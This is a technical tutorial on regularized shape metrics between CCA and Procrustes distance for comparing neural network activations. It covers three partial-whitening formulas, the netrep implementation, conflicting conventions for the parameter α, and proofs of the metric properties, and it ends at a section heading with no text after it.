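# Regularized shape metrics between CCA and Procrustes distance: computing them, checking them and choosing the whitening parameter

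## Two ways to compare the activations of two networks

A shape metric is a distance between two neural networks, computed from the activity of their internal units on the same inputs. Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience use such distances to ask whether two trained models, two brain regions, or a model and a brain region represent the same images or sentences in similar ways. In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, the neuroscientist Alex Williams notes that a recent literature review found well over 30 measures for comparing representations, many of them more closely related than their users realize.

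Procrustes distance and canonical correlation analysis (CCA) are two of the oldest ways to compare the activations of two networks, and both come from statistics. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) still lists them among the classic methods. They differ in one step, which determines whether the variance of the activations affects the comparison. Regularized shape metrics interpolate between the two.

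### The activation matrix

When a network processes m inputs, such as test images, each of the n neurons in a given layer responds to each input with a number, its activation. The activation matrix X holds these numbers, with one row per input and one column per neuron. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) defines a neuron's representation as its responses to a finite set of inputs, which is a column of X, regardless of the neuron's weights or position in the layer.

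A second network gives a second matrix Y for the same inputs. Each row belongs to the same image in X and Y, but the columns do not correspond, because training starts from random weights and nothing ties neuron 12 of one network to neuron 12 of the other. Reordering the neurons of a layer, along with the weights attached to them, does not even change what the network computes. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the family of distances treated here, points out that a matrix and a copy of it with shuffled columns should count as identical, yet subtracting one from the other almost never gives zero.

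Searching for the best reordering of units has limited use, because networks trained on identical tasks tend to reach solutions in which one-to-one matches between units are hard to find (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018, *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*). A signal that one network concentrates in a single neuron may be spread across twenty in another. A more flexible approach allows any rotation or reflection of the activation space before subtracting, which includes every reordering as a special case. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) justifies the choice of rotations by how networks train. If the random initial weights favor no direction, training with rotated activations produces the same distribution of training paths as training without the rotation. An arbitrary linear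 transformation would change that distribution.

Researchers usually center the matrices before comparing them by subtracting each column's mean from that column, so that a constant offset in a neuron's activity does not affect the comparison. From here on, X and Y stand for centered matrices.

A direction is a weighted combination of neurons. Principal component analysis finds the principal directions, which are uncorrelated with one another and come in order of decreasing variance. The singular value decomposition delivers them in one step:

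X = U S Vᵀ

The columns of V are the principal directions. The columns of U are the corresponding patterns of response over the m inputs, each scaled to length one. The diagonal matrix S holds the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ sₙ, which give the size of the activations along each direction, and s² is the variance along that direction summed over inputs. The eigenvectors of the scatter matrix XᵀX are the principal directions, and its eigenvalues are the s². Dividing XᵀX by the number of inputs gives the covariance matrix. Williams and colleagues call XᵀX itself the covariance. The difference is a constant factor, which is harmless in this section but matters once whitening is only partial.

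### The Procrustes problem and its solution

Each row of X is a point in n-dimensional space, so a network's responses to m inputs form a cloud of m points. The statistician David Kendall defined the shape of such a cloud as what remains after ignoring its position, orientation and overall size. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (Harvey, Larsen and Williams, 2023) applies this definition to networks and also ignores reflections, because relabeling neurons can involve a reflection.

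The orthogonal Procrustes problem asks for the rotation or reflection Q that brings one cloud as close as possible to the other:

minimize ‖X − YQ‖ over all Q with QᵀQ = I

Here ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. (Procrustes was the bandit of Greek myth who stretched or trimmed his victims to fit his bed.) Peter Schönemann solved the problem in the 1960s, and the solution takes only a few lines. Expanding the square gives

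‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(XᵀYQ)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on Q, so the task is to make tr(XᵀYQ) as large as possible. Take the singular value decomposition XᵀY = L D Rᵀ, with singular values σ₁, …, σₙ on the diagonal of D. Moving L around to the other end inside the trace gives tr(D · RᵀQL). The matrix RᵀQL is a product of orthogonal matrices and hence orthogonal itself, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1. The trace therefore cannot exceed σ₁ + … + σₙ, and it reaches that value when RᵀQL is the identity, which means Q = RLᵀ.

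The lemma in the supplement of Williams and colleagues states these factors in reverse order. Its proof ends with them in the order given here, so code based on the supplement should follow the proof.

So the similarity of two activation matrices after the best alignment is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. Two distances follow from it. The Euclidean version, Procrustes distance proper, is what remains after alignment:

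d(X, Y) = √( ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(σ₁ + … + σₙ) )

The angular version divides out the overall size of both matrices and converts the result to an angle in radians:

θ(X, Y) = arccos( (σ₁ + … + σₙ) / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖) )

Doubling every activation in one network changes d but not θ. Since the sum of singular values is never negative, θ lies between 0 and π/2, about 1.57. If we first scale both matrices to norm 1, d² lies between 0 and 2 and cos θ = 1 − d²/2, so each version can be computed from the other. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) describes centering and normalizing as standard practice. Both versions obey the triangle inequality.

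Harvey and colleagues note that the formulas work unchanged when the networks have different numbers of neurons, and give the same result as padding the narrower matrix with columns of zeros. They also note that d is zero exactly when each pair of inputs is as far apart in one network as in the other.

### Whitening turns Procrustes into CCA

Directions with large singular values dominate the Procrustes similarity. If two networks share a response pattern with singular value 10 in each, that pattern adds 10 × 10 = 100 to the sum, while a shared pattern with singular value 1 in each adds 1.

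Whitening removes this imbalance. It is a linear transformation that makes all directions uncorrelated and equal in variance, and one way to carry it out is

A = X (XᵀX)^(−1/2)

Substituting X = U S Vᵀ gives A = U Vᵀ. Every singular value is now 1, so the scatter matrix of A is the identity, and the response patterns in U are unchanged. The inverse square root exists only if X has no zero singular values, but real layers often have some.

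CCA, which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936, finds a direction in X and a direction in Y whose responses over the inputs have the highest possible correlation. It then finds a second pair with the highest correlation among directions uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. The results are the canonical correlations ρ₁ ≥ … ≥ ρₙ, each between 0 and 1. Rescaling a direction does not change a correlation, so the canonical correlations do not depend on how much variance each direction has. To get a single number, most users average the canonical correlations or their squares, the two standard choices according to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023).

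The two procedures look unrelated, but CCA is the Procrustes problem on whitened data. Williams and colleagues show it by a change of variables. Assume that both networks have n neurons, and collect the directions CCA seeks in two matrices F and G. The problem is then to

maximize tr(FᵀXᵀYG) subject to FᵀXᵀXF = GᵀYᵀYG = I

Let H = (XᵀX)^(1/2) F and K = (YᵀY)^(1/2) G, and let A and B be the whitened versions of X and Y. The constraints become HᵀH = KᵀK = I, so H and K are orthogonal matrices. The quantity to maximize becomes tr(HᵀAᵀBK), which equals tr(AᵀBQ) with Q = KHᵀ. Maximizing this over orthogonal Q is the Procrustes problem with A and B in place of X and Y.

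Its solution is the sum of the singular values of AᵀB, and these singular values are the canonical correlations. A and B each have n singular values equal to 1, so ‖A‖ ‖B‖ = √n · √n = n, and the angular distance becomes

θ(A, B) = arccos( (ρ₁ + … + ρₙ) / n )

the arccosine of the mean canonical correlation. (A warning about notation: in the main text of the 2021 paper ρ already includes the division by n, and where the supplement prints σ = ρ/n it should read ρ = σ/n.)

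The Procrustes distance is therefore zero if a rotation or reflection takes one centered matrix to the other. The CCA distance is zero if some invertible linear transformation does, even one that stretches some directions a thousandfold and shrinks others.

### An example with singular values 10 and 1

Suppose a network has two neurons, and the first responds to four inputs with 5, 5, −5, −5 and the second with 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5. Both sets of responses have mean zero and they are uncorrelated, so the neurons are the principal directions. Their squared responses sum to 100 and 1, so the singular values are 10 and 1, and the first direction holds 100/101, or about 99%, of the variance. After whitening, the responses are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, and each direction holds half the variance.

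The table compares this network with three others that also have singular values 10 and 1.

| Second network | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Procrustes angle | CCA angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares only the large pattern | 5, 5, −5, −5 | 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.05 |
| Shares only the small pattern | 5, −5, −5, 5 | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 1.56 | 1.05 |
| Shares both, with sizes exchanged | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 5, −5, 5, −5 | 1.37 | 0 |

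In the top row, the singular values of XᵀY are 100 and 0, so the Procrustes angle is arccos(100/101), which is close to perfect agreement. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0, so the CCA angle is the arccosine of their mean, arccos(1/2), or 60 degrees. In the middle row, the networks match on only 1% of their variance. The Procrustes angle is nearly 90 degrees, but the CCA angle is still 60 degrees. Kornblith and colleagues object to CCA because it gives the same score to two networks that match only in their large components as to two that match only in their small ones.

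The bottom row shows a case where Procrustes distance can mislead. Both networks carry the same two signals, and a later layer could extract either signal from either network, but the Procrustes angle between the networks is large.

### Are small directions noise or signal?

The argument for weighting all directions equally is that the next layer can compensate for any invertible linear change to the activations. That layer multiplies X by a weight matrix W, and replacing X with XM and W with M⁻¹W, for any invertible matrix M, leaves the product unchanged. A direction with tiny variance can therefore matter as much as one with large variance if the weights applied to it are large. Kornblith and colleagues accept this argument but reply that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns first along the directions of largest variance, and that networks trained from different random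 starts develop similar large components. They therefore think a comparison should take the variance along each direction into account. The two positions are compatible, since the first concerns what a finished network computes and the second concerns how training tends to arrange it. Which one is relevant depends on the purpose of the comparison.

A more practical worry is noise. Raghu and colleagues describe many low-variance directions in neural networks as "primarily noise". Their method, SVCCA, drops them by keeping only enough principal directions to explain 99% of the variance, and then applies CCA to those. Their best-known evidence comes from an image classifier with a layer of 512 neurons, which was nearly as accurate when that layer was restricted to 25 directions. This shows that most directions were dispensable, but not quite that the low-variance ones were, because SVCCA ranked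 the directions by how well they matched a second network rather than by their variance.

Morcos and colleagues found something similar by following networks through training. Many canonical correlations between a layer during training and the same layer at the end kept changing well after the network's performance had settled. The 100 directions that stabilized early stayed stable, while the 100 least stable ones kept drifting. A plain average gives the drifting directions the same weight as the stable ones, so it understates how much two networks share. Morcos and colleagues therefore used a weighted average that gives more weight to canonical correlations whose directions account for more of the layer's activity. This average is not symmetric, because the weights come from one of the two networks.

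Both remedies are still used, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes them as ways of making CCA depend on high-variance directions. A hard cutoff is crude, though. In the four-input example, the first direction alone passes the 99% threshold, so SVCCA would discard the second and give perfect agreement in the top row of the table. The appendix of the SVCCA paper states the rule with singular values instead of their squares. Under that version, the first direction reaches only 10/11, or 91%, so both directions are kept.

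Small directions can also carry information that a network uses. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network trained to classify its inputs by two features, an easy linear one and a hard nonlinear one. It learned both well enough to classify held-out inputs perfectly, but in its last hidden layer the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature around 5%. If two such networks had the same variances and differed only in that 5%, their normalized Procrustes similarity would still be at least 0.95, although they might perform one of the two tasks quite differently. The researchers saw this kind of distortion with representational similarity analysis, which compares the distances between pairs of inputs. Networks trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained on the easy feature alone, and very different from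 those trained on the hard one.

Lampinen and colleagues also warn against whitening, because ignoring variance introduces another large bias. Their network's output has only two dimensions, so all but two dimensions of the layer must be irrelevant to behavior. Whitening gives each of n directions 1/n of the total variance. In a layer of 100 neurons, the two relevant directions would together hold 2% of the variance, and the share of a hard feature confined to one direction would fall from about 5% to 1%. Whitening raises the share only of directions with below-average variance, and in a wide layer a useful direction can easily have above-average variance.

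A user who suspects signal in the low-variance directions and noise in the very lowest has reason to distrust both full whitening and no whitening. Williams and colleagues introduce a parameter α that gives full whitening at 0, none at 1 and partial whitening in between. This leaves open how to define partial whitening and how much of it to apply.

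## Computing a partly whitened distance with three formulas

Full whitening sets every singular value of an activation matrix to 1, while Procrustes distance leaves the singular values unchanged. Partial whitening needs a formula for the values in between. In the main text of their 2021 paper, Williams and colleagues use a formula that blends the whitening matrix with the identity, but in the *Supplementary Information* they use one based on ridge regression. A comment in netrep, the Python package that Williams (2022) published for computing these distances, mentions a third formula, which raises each singular value to a power. The blend, ridge and power formulas agree at α = 0 and α = 1, but at α = 0.5 the distances they give for the same two networks can differ by more than 0.8 radians, when the maximum distance is 1.57.

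### The steps of the computation

The formulas differ only in how they rescale each principal direction, so one algorithm serves for all of them.

X and Y must have the same number of columns before the distance is computed. The user can pad the narrower matrix with columns of zeros or reduce both matrices to a common number of principal directions. In *Neural Networks as Paths Through the Space of Representations*, Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2022) compared layers of very different widths within image classifiers by keeping the top 100 principal directions of wide layers and padding narrow layers to 100 columns.

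The algorithm centers each matrix and then decomposes its scatter matrix into principal directions and squared singular values:

XᵀX = V S² Vᵀ

The chosen formula supplies a multiplier g(s) for each direction. Putting the multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix g(S) gives the partial whitening matrix

Z = V g(S) Vᵀ

Multiplying X by Z rotates the activations onto the principal directions, rescales each one and rotates the result back. With X = U S Vᵀ, the product is

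A = XZ = U f(S) Vᵀ, where f(s) = s · g(s)

The response patterns in U and the principal directions in V stay the same, and the singular values change from s to f(s). Applying the same formula to Y, with Y's own directions and singular values, gives B.

The last step is to do the Procrustes alignment and compute its angle θ as before, but with A and B in place of X and Y. The cosine of θ is the sum of the singular values of AᵀB divided by ‖A‖ ‖B‖, where ‖A‖² is now the sum of the f(s)².

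The transposes need care when computing the rotation itself, for instance to plot two networks in one space. Lange and colleagues write the singular value decomposition as UΣVᵀ and the rotation as VᵀUᵀ. The rotation formula is correct only if its V is the already transposed factor that numerical libraries return.

Forming XᵀX and AᵀB takes O(mn²) operations, and each decomposition takes O(n³). The total is O(mn² + n³), which is also the order Williams and colleagues give for plain Procrustes distance, so partial whitening multiplies the time by at most a constant factor. Doubling the number of inputs, m, at most doubles the time, while doubling the number of neurons, n, can multiply it by up to eight.

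Much of this work does not depend on α. Write the second network as Y = U′ S′ V′ᵀ. Then

AᵀB = V f(S) (UᵀU′) f(S′) V′ᵀ

The singular values depend only on the middle part, because the outer rotations V and V′ do not affect them. The matrix UᵀU′ holds the correlations between the response patterns of the two networks, and α only rescales its rows and columns. Once UᵀU′ has been computed, each further value of α requires one n × n decomposition, regardless of the number of inputs.

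The partial whitening of one network also does not depend on which network it is compared with, so a collection of K networks needs only K whitening steps, followed by K(K − 1)/2 alignments. An example notebook in netrep compares all 2,016 pairs of 64 simulated networks, with 64 neurons each, on 1,024 inputs in about seven seconds on a machine with 128 processors. That example uses α = 1, which requires no whitening. At other values of α, netrep's standard method for comparing a collection whitens both networks again for every pair. A separate function can store the whitened matrices instead, but this option is off by default and only works for networks of equal width.

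Convolutional layers in image networks can make n very large. Such a layer applies the same filters at every position of an image, so its activations have a height, a width and a number of channels, one per filter. Williams and colleagues analyzed layers with 32 × 32 positions and 128 channels. Treating every channel at every position as a separate neuron would give 131,072 columns and a scatter matrix with about 17 billion entries. They instead treated each position of each image as a separate row, which leaves 128 columns. This comparison is also stricter, because it permits only rotations that mix channels in the same way at every position. Two layers with the same features in differently scrambled positions no longer count as equivalent.

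### Blending the whitening matrix with the identity

The main text of Williams and colleagues defines partial whitening as a weighted average of doing nothing and whitening fully:

A = X (αI + (1 − α)(XᵀX)^(−1/2))

The inverse square root of XᵀX has the same principal directions as XᵀX and multiplies each one by 1/s. The identity matrix multiplies every direction by 1. The weighted average therefore multiplies a direction by α + (1 − α)/s, and its singular value becomes

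f(s) = s (α + (1 − α)/s) = αs + (1 − α)

This is a straight line between 1 at α = 0 and s at α = 1.

The four-input network from the earlier example has singular values 10 and 1. At α = 0.5 the multipliers are 0.55 and 1, so the first neuron's responses shrink from ±5 to ±2.75, the second neuron's stay the same, and the new singular values are 5.5 and 1. When this network is compared with the one that carries the same two patterns with their sizes exchanged, both singular values of AᵀB are 5.5 × 1 = 5.5, which add up to 11, and ‖A‖ ‖B‖ = 5.5² + 1² = 31.25. The angle is arccos(11/31.25), or 1.21 radians.

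The derivation works only with the symmetric whitening matrix V S⁻¹ Vᵀ, known as ZCA (zero-phase component analysis) whitening. Many programs use V S⁻¹ instead, which leaves out the rotation back to the original neurons. With full whitening, both matrices give the same distance because the Procrustes step removes any rotation. The choice does affect the distance with partial whitening, because averaging the identity with V S⁻¹ adds the original activations to a rotated copy of the whitened ones. The result then depends on how the principal directions lie relative to the neurons, so rotating a network's activations could change its distance to other networks.

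### Ridge CCA and its origin in econometrics

The *Supplementary Information* starts from the CCA problem with its two weight matrices F and G. The constraint FᵀXᵀXF = I fixes the size of the responses XF but puts no limit on the weights. If a direction has a singular value of 0.001, a weight of 1,000 will bring its response up to size one. The supplement changes the constraint on F to

Fᵀ((1 − α)XᵀX + αI)F = I

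and the constraint on G in the same way. For a single column w of F, this means

(1 − α)‖Xw‖² + α‖w‖² = 1

so large responses and large weights now draw on the same budget. At α = 0 only the responses count, which is CCA. At α = 1 only the weights count, F and G become orthogonal matrices, and the problem turns into Procrustes alignment.

The change of variables that turned CCA into a Procrustes problem works here too. Let M = (1 − α)XᵀX + αI and H = M^(1/2) F. The constraint becomes HᵀH = I, and the matrix to align is

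A = X ((1 − α)XᵀX + αI)^(−1/2)

(The supplement prints this change of variables without the factor F, and later leaves a transpose out of the definition of Q. With both restored, the derivation goes through.) Along a principal direction with singular value s, the matrix M has the eigenvalue (1 − α)s² + α, so the multiplier is one over its square root and

f(s) = s / √((1 − α)s² + α)

At α = 0 this is s/s = 1, and at α = 1 it is s.

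The ridge CCA score is the sum of the singular values of AᵀB. The shape metric also divides this sum by ‖A‖ ‖B‖. Without that division, the score of a network compared with itself would depend on α and on the network's singular values, so no fixed score would correspond to a distance of zero.

The idea goes back to the economist Hrishikesh Vinod, who studied joint production, where one process yields several products, as sheep yield wool and meat. Vinod (1968), in *Econometrics of Joint Production*, argued that ordinary least squares regression gives inconsistent estimates in this situation. CCA can relate a whole set of outputs to a whole set of inputs, but Vinod noted that certain problems had limited its use in econometrics. One well-known difficulty is that economic variables tend to move together, which makes XᵀX nearly impossible to invert reliably. Ridge regression, which Arthur Hoerl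 and Robert Kennard introduced in 1970, deals with this by adding a constant to the diagonal of XᵀX. In 1976 Vinod applied the same method to CCA, with one constant for each set of variables, and called it "canonical ridge". Williams and colleagues cite the 1976 paper as their source for regularized canonical correlations.

Vinod's constant and α are two ways of writing the same setting. Taking out the factor 1 − α gives

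(1 − α)XᵀX + αI = (1 − α)(XᵀX + kI), with k = α/(1 − α)

and the factor cancels in the angle. So α = 0.5 means adding 1 to every squared singular value, α = 0.75 means adding 3, and α = 0.99 means adding 99. As k grows without limit, XᵀX becomes negligible next to kI, the transformation shrinks all directions equally, and the distance becomes Procrustes distance. (Similar measures that sum the squares of the singular values of AᵀB end in centered kernel alignment, or CKA, instead.)

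The main text of the 2021 paper calls the values from its blend formula "ridge regularized canonical correlation coefficients" and refers readers to the supplement for details, but only the supplement's formula fits that description. The difference matters when the covariance matrix has no inverse, a case for which the main text recommends α > 0. With the supplement's ridge formula, any α above 0 makes the matrix invertible. The blend still contains (XᵀX)^(−1/2) at every α below 1, so a direction with no variance causes a division by zero that a program has to handle separately.

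### Raising singular values to a power

The comment in netrep suggests replacing the multiplier with λ^(−(1−α)/2), where λ is an eigenvalue of XᵀX. Since λ = s², the multiplier is s^(α−1), and

f(s) = s · s^(α−1) = s^α

Each singular value s becomes 1 at α = 0, becomes √s at α = 0.5, and stays s at α = 1. At α = 0.5, the variance along each direction becomes s, so the direction is weighted by its original standard deviation rather than by its variance, as in Procrustes distance.

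On a logarithmic scale, α is the fraction of each difference between singular values that remains after partial whitening. If one singular value is 100 times as large as another, it is 10 times as large after partial whitening with α = 0.5, whatever the two values were. The blend and ridge formulas lack this property because they mix s with fixed numbers, so their effect depends on the units of the activations and the number of inputs.

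### How much whitening the same α gives

The table shows the size of a direction with s = 10 after partial whitening, relative to a direction with s = 1. All three formulas leave a singular value of 1 unchanged, so each entry equals f(10).

| α | Blend | Power | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 3.25 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 3.16 | 1.41 |
| 0.75 | 7.75 | 5.62 | 1.97 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

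The blend column rises by 2.25 at each step because its ratio, 10α + (1 − α), is linear in α. In the power column, each step multiplies the ratio by about 1.78.

The ridge column stays close to 1 for most of the range and then rises steeply, because k has little effect on the direction with s = 10 until it is comparable to s² = 100, and it only reaches 99 at α = 0.99. At α = 0.5 the formula adds 1 to 100, which changes almost nothing. Even at α = 0.9 the ratio is only 3.03, and it rises the rest of the way to 10 in the last tenth of the range. A researcher who wants a ratio of 5 would have to choose α = 0.44 with the blend, 0.70 with the power formula and 0.97 with ridge.

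It would be easy to conclude that ridge always whitens more than the blend at a given α, but that holds only for large singular values. Add a third direction with s = 0.1. At α = 0.5 the blend turns 10, 1 and 0.1 into 5.5, 1 and 0.55. Ridge turns them into 1.41, 1 and 0.14. Among the two smaller directions, the blend has removed most of the difference and ridge has removed little of it. (The power formula gives 3.16, 1 and 0.32, and treats both gaps alike.)

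This is because the blend has a lower bound and ridge has an upper bound. The blend, αs + (1 − α), cannot fall below 1 − α, so it raises all directions with very small s to about the same level and nearly preserves the proportions among those with large s. Ridge, s/√((1 − α)s² + α), cannot exceed 1/√(1 − α), so it brings all directions with large s to about the same level and keeps the proportions among those with small s.

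Ridge works fairly well for a user who suspects that the low-variance directions contain signal and the very lowest contain noise, provided k lies between the squared singular values of the signal and those of the noise. The signal directions then count about equally and the noise stays small. The blend amplifies the very lowest directions most. The power formula amplifies them too, but it keeps the directions in the same order of size and raises the ratio between any two to a fixed power.

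The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of α. The next table gives the angle between the original network and each of the other three in the four-input example, at α = 0.5.

| Second network | Blend | Power | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares only the large pattern | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Shares only the small pattern | 1.54 | 1.48 | 1.23 |
| Shares both, with sizes exchanged | 1.21 | 0.96 | 0.34 |

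The Procrustes angles for the same networks were 0.14, 1.56 and 1.37, and the CCA angles were 1.05, 1.05 and 0. At the middle of its range, the blend is still close to Procrustes distance, while ridge is already much closer to CCA. The blend and ridge also give different networks as the nearest to the original.

### What netrep runs

netrep runs the blend. Its class LinearMetric computes the distance and calls a function named whiten for the partial whitening. By default LinearMetric sets α to 1, centers the columns, pads the narrower matrix with zeros and returns the angle. The package's guide recommends starting with α = 1.

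The whiten function follows the steps above with a few additions. If α is within one ten-millionth of 1, it returns the matrix untouched. Otherwise it decomposes XᵀX, without dividing by the number of inputs, and raises any eigenvalue below 10⁻⁷ to that value, which avoids the division by zero. It then computes the multipliers α + (1 − α)/√λ and multiplies all of them by one more constant:

c = √( (s₁² + … + sₙ²) / (f(s₁)² + … + f(sₙ)²) )

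This makes the total variance after partial whitening equal to the total variance before it. In the four-input example at α = 0.5, the blend reduces the total from 101 to 31.25, so c is about 1.80. Multiplying by c changes the singular values from 5.5 and 1 to 9.89 and 1.80, which keeps their ratio at 5.5.

The constant does not affect the angle, but it does affect the Euclidean distance, which LinearMetric can also return. Lange and colleagues point out that at α = 0 the Euclidean distance ignores the overall size of the activations, because whitening removes it. Their version has no rescaling step. In netrep, rescaling restores the size, so a network and a copy with all activations doubled have a Euclidean distance well above zero even at α = 0. Anyone reproducing a Euclidean result from one program in another has to check for this step.

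After whitening, LinearMetric rotates both matrices into a shared space instead of rotating one onto the other, which gives the same distance. It stores the fitted means and transformations, so a user can fit them on one set of inputs and measure the distance on another.

The package also contains traces of the ridge formula. Williams has commented out an unfinished class for nonlinear comparisons, which starts from the m × m matrix XXᵀ. The nonzero eigenvalues of that matrix are again the s², and with its second regularization setting at zero the class would turn each one into

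s² / √((1 − α)s⁴ + αs²) = s / √((1 − α)s² + α)

So all three formulas appear somewhere in the code, and only the blend is in use.

Lange and colleagues wrote their own program for these distances. It also uses the blend, with α running in the same direction, but it divides the scatter matrix by the number of inputs before whitening, which changes what intermediate values of α mean. This does not affect the results in their paper, because they report shape metrics only at α = 0. They chose that value for its additional invariances when comparing layers of different shapes and types.

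### Other meanings of the letter α

In the work of Williams and colleagues, a larger α means more regularization and less whitening. A "fully regularized" metric in the paper or the netrep guide has α = 1 and no whitening.

Other researchers let α measure the whitening itself. Petiton, Grigis and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Clinical Interpretability of Linear Neuroimaging Models Through Feature Whitening*, used brain scans to distinguish people with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia from healthy controls. Matching regions in the left and right halves of the brain have strongly correlated volumes, which makes it hard to interpret the weight a classifier gives to either one. To reduce the correlation within each pair, they used the matrix

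αW + (1 − α)I

where W is the full whitening matrix. This is the blend with α and 1 − α exchanged, so α = 1 is full whitening. For the left–right pairs they set α to 0.3, because the correlation between the two sides may itself differ between patients and controls and they wanted to keep part of it.

Reading that 0.3 in the other convention would lead to a very different analysis. Petiton and colleagues standardize each measurement first and compute W from the correlation matrix. If two regions have a correlation of 0.8, the blend with α = 0.3 lowers it to 0.61 under their definition of α, but to 0.27 under the definition Williams and colleagues use.

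Even within netrep the letter has two meanings. The package includes metrics for networks whose responses vary when the same input is repeated, as the responses of biological neurons do. One of them, GaussianStochasticMetric, describes the responses to each input by a mean and a covariance matrix, and its α sets the relative weight of the two. The squared distance is the average over inputs of

α · (squared distance between the means) + (2 − α) · (squared distance between the covariances)

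after alignment. This α runs from 0 to 2. At 0 only the covariances count and at 2 only the means. At 1 both count equally, and the result is the 2-Wasserstein distance, a standard distance between probability distributions, here for two normal distributions.

The α in GaussianStochasticMetric does not control whitening. Both this class and LinearMetric default to α = 1 and accept any value from 0 to 1, so a user who switches from one to the other and keeps α = 0.5 will get no error message. The counterpart of LinearMetric at α = 1 is GaussianStochasticMetric at α = 2, which gives the Euclidean Procrustes distance between the mean responses, up to a constant factor and without centering.

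## Which metric properties hold for each value of α

A distance is a metric if it meets three conditions. The distance from X to Y must equal the distance from Y to X (symmetry). It must never exceed the distance from X to Z plus the distance from Z to Y, for any third item Z (the triangle inequality). And it must be zero only if X and Y count as equivalent. The partly whitened distances meet the first two conditions at every fixed α, under all three formulas. The third condition needs more care, because which networks are at distance zero depends on α and, in the angular version, on the formula.

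### Proof of symmetry and the triangle inequality

For a fixed α, partial whitening transforms each matrix separately, turning X into A and Y into B. The distance between X and Y is therefore the aligned distance between A and B. If the aligned distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality for all matrices, it does so for the whitened ones, so the distance between the original networks has both properties. The rest of the proof does not depend on the value of α.

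It remains to show that alignment preserves the two properties. The *Supplementary Information* proves this for any metric g and any group of transformations that leave g unchanged. Here g(A, B) is either ‖A − B‖ or the angle between A and B before alignment, the transformations are the orthogonal matrices, and the aligned distance is

h(A, B) = minimum of g(A, BQ) over all orthogonal Q

The proof relies on two facts. Multiplying both matrices by the same Q does not change g, because it preserves norms and inner products. Orthogonal matrices also form a group, so their inverses and products are orthogonal.

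For symmetry, let Q be the best alignment of B to A. Multiplying both matrices by Q⁻¹ gives

h(A, B) = g(A, BQ) = g(AQ⁻¹, B)

Since Q⁻¹ is a permitted alignment of A to B, though perhaps not the best one, h(B, A) is at most h(A, B). Swapping A and B in this argument gives the opposite inequality, so the two are equal.

For the triangle inequality, take a third matrix C. Let Q₁ be the best alignment of C to A, and Q₂ the best alignment of B to C. Then

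h(A, B) ≤ g(A, BQ₂Q₁)
≤ g(A, CQ₁) + g(CQ₁, BQ₂Q₁)
= g(A, CQ₁) + g(C, BQ₂)
= h(A, C) + h(C, B)

The first line holds because Q₂Q₁ is a permitted alignment of B to A, and the best alignment gives a distance no larger than this one. The second line is the triangle inequality for g, with CQ₁ as the intermediate point. The third removes Q₁ from both matrices in the last term, and the fourth uses the definitions of Q₁ and Q₂.

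The triangle inequality for g itself is immediate in the Euclidean case, since A − B is the sum of A − C and C − B. For angles, scale all three matrices to norm 1, and let a be the angle between A and C and b the angle between C and B. Then

A = C cos a + U sin a and B = C cos b + V sin b

where U and V have norm 1 and are orthogonal to C. The inner product of A and B is cos a cos b plus sin a sin b times the inner product of U and V. That last inner product is at least −1, so the total is at least cos a cos b − sin a sin b, which equals cos(a + b). A larger cosine means a smaller angle, so the angle between A and B is at most a + b. (If a + b exceeds π there is nothing to prove. The supplement defines U and V without scaling them to norm 1, which its proof requires.)

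### Which networks are at distance zero

The Euclidean distance is zero exactly when A = BQ for some orthogonal Q. How X and Y are then related depends on α. We assume that X and Y both have full rank, so that no singular value is zero.

At α = 0, whitening multiplies X by an invertible matrix Z and Y by an invertible matrix Z′. If the distance is zero, then XZ = YZ′Q for some orthogonal matrix Q, so X = YZ′QZ⁻¹, which is an invertible linear transformation of Y. Conversely, if X = YM for some invertible M, the columns of XZ and YZ′ are orthonormal bases of the same space, so an orthogonal matrix maps one to the other and the distance is zero. Two networks are therefore at distance zero exactly when they are invertible linear transformations of each other, apart from constant offsets, which centering removes. Williams and colleagues write this relation as X = YW + b without requiring W to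 be invertible, but W must be invertible for the relation to hold in both directions.

Above α = 0, the equation A = BQ implies AAᵀ = BBᵀ, and

AAᵀ = U f(S)² Uᵀ

So A and B have the same singular values f(s), with the same response patterns for each value. When α > 0, f is strictly increasing under the blend, ridge and power formulas, so each f(s) comes from only one s. X and Y therefore also have the same singular values and patterns, which makes X a rotation or reflection of Y. The argument fails at α = 0 because f(s) is 1 for every s, so the original singular values cannot be recovered.

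The distance is therefore invariant to every invertible linear transformation at α = 0, but even at α = 0.001 it is invariant only to rotations and reflections, as Procrustes distance is. The distance still changes continuously with α. In the earlier example, the network with singular values 10 and 1 is an invertible linear transformation of the one with those values swapped. Under the blend, the angle between them is 0 at α = 0, 0.009 at α = 0.001, 0.09 at α = 0.01 and 0.60 at α = 0.1.

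However, linearly related networks can be far apart even when α is small. If the exchanged singular values are 1,000 and 1, the blend gives an angle of 1.39 at α = 0.01. For any α above zero, a strong enough linear transformation can move a network almost to the maximum angle of 1.57. With ridge, the upper bound on f limits the effect of extreme stretching, but extreme shrinking can still move a network almost to the maximum angle.

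Because of netrep's rescaling step, the Euclidean score at α = 0 is zero for linearly related networks only if their total variances match.

### Different shapes at angular distance zero

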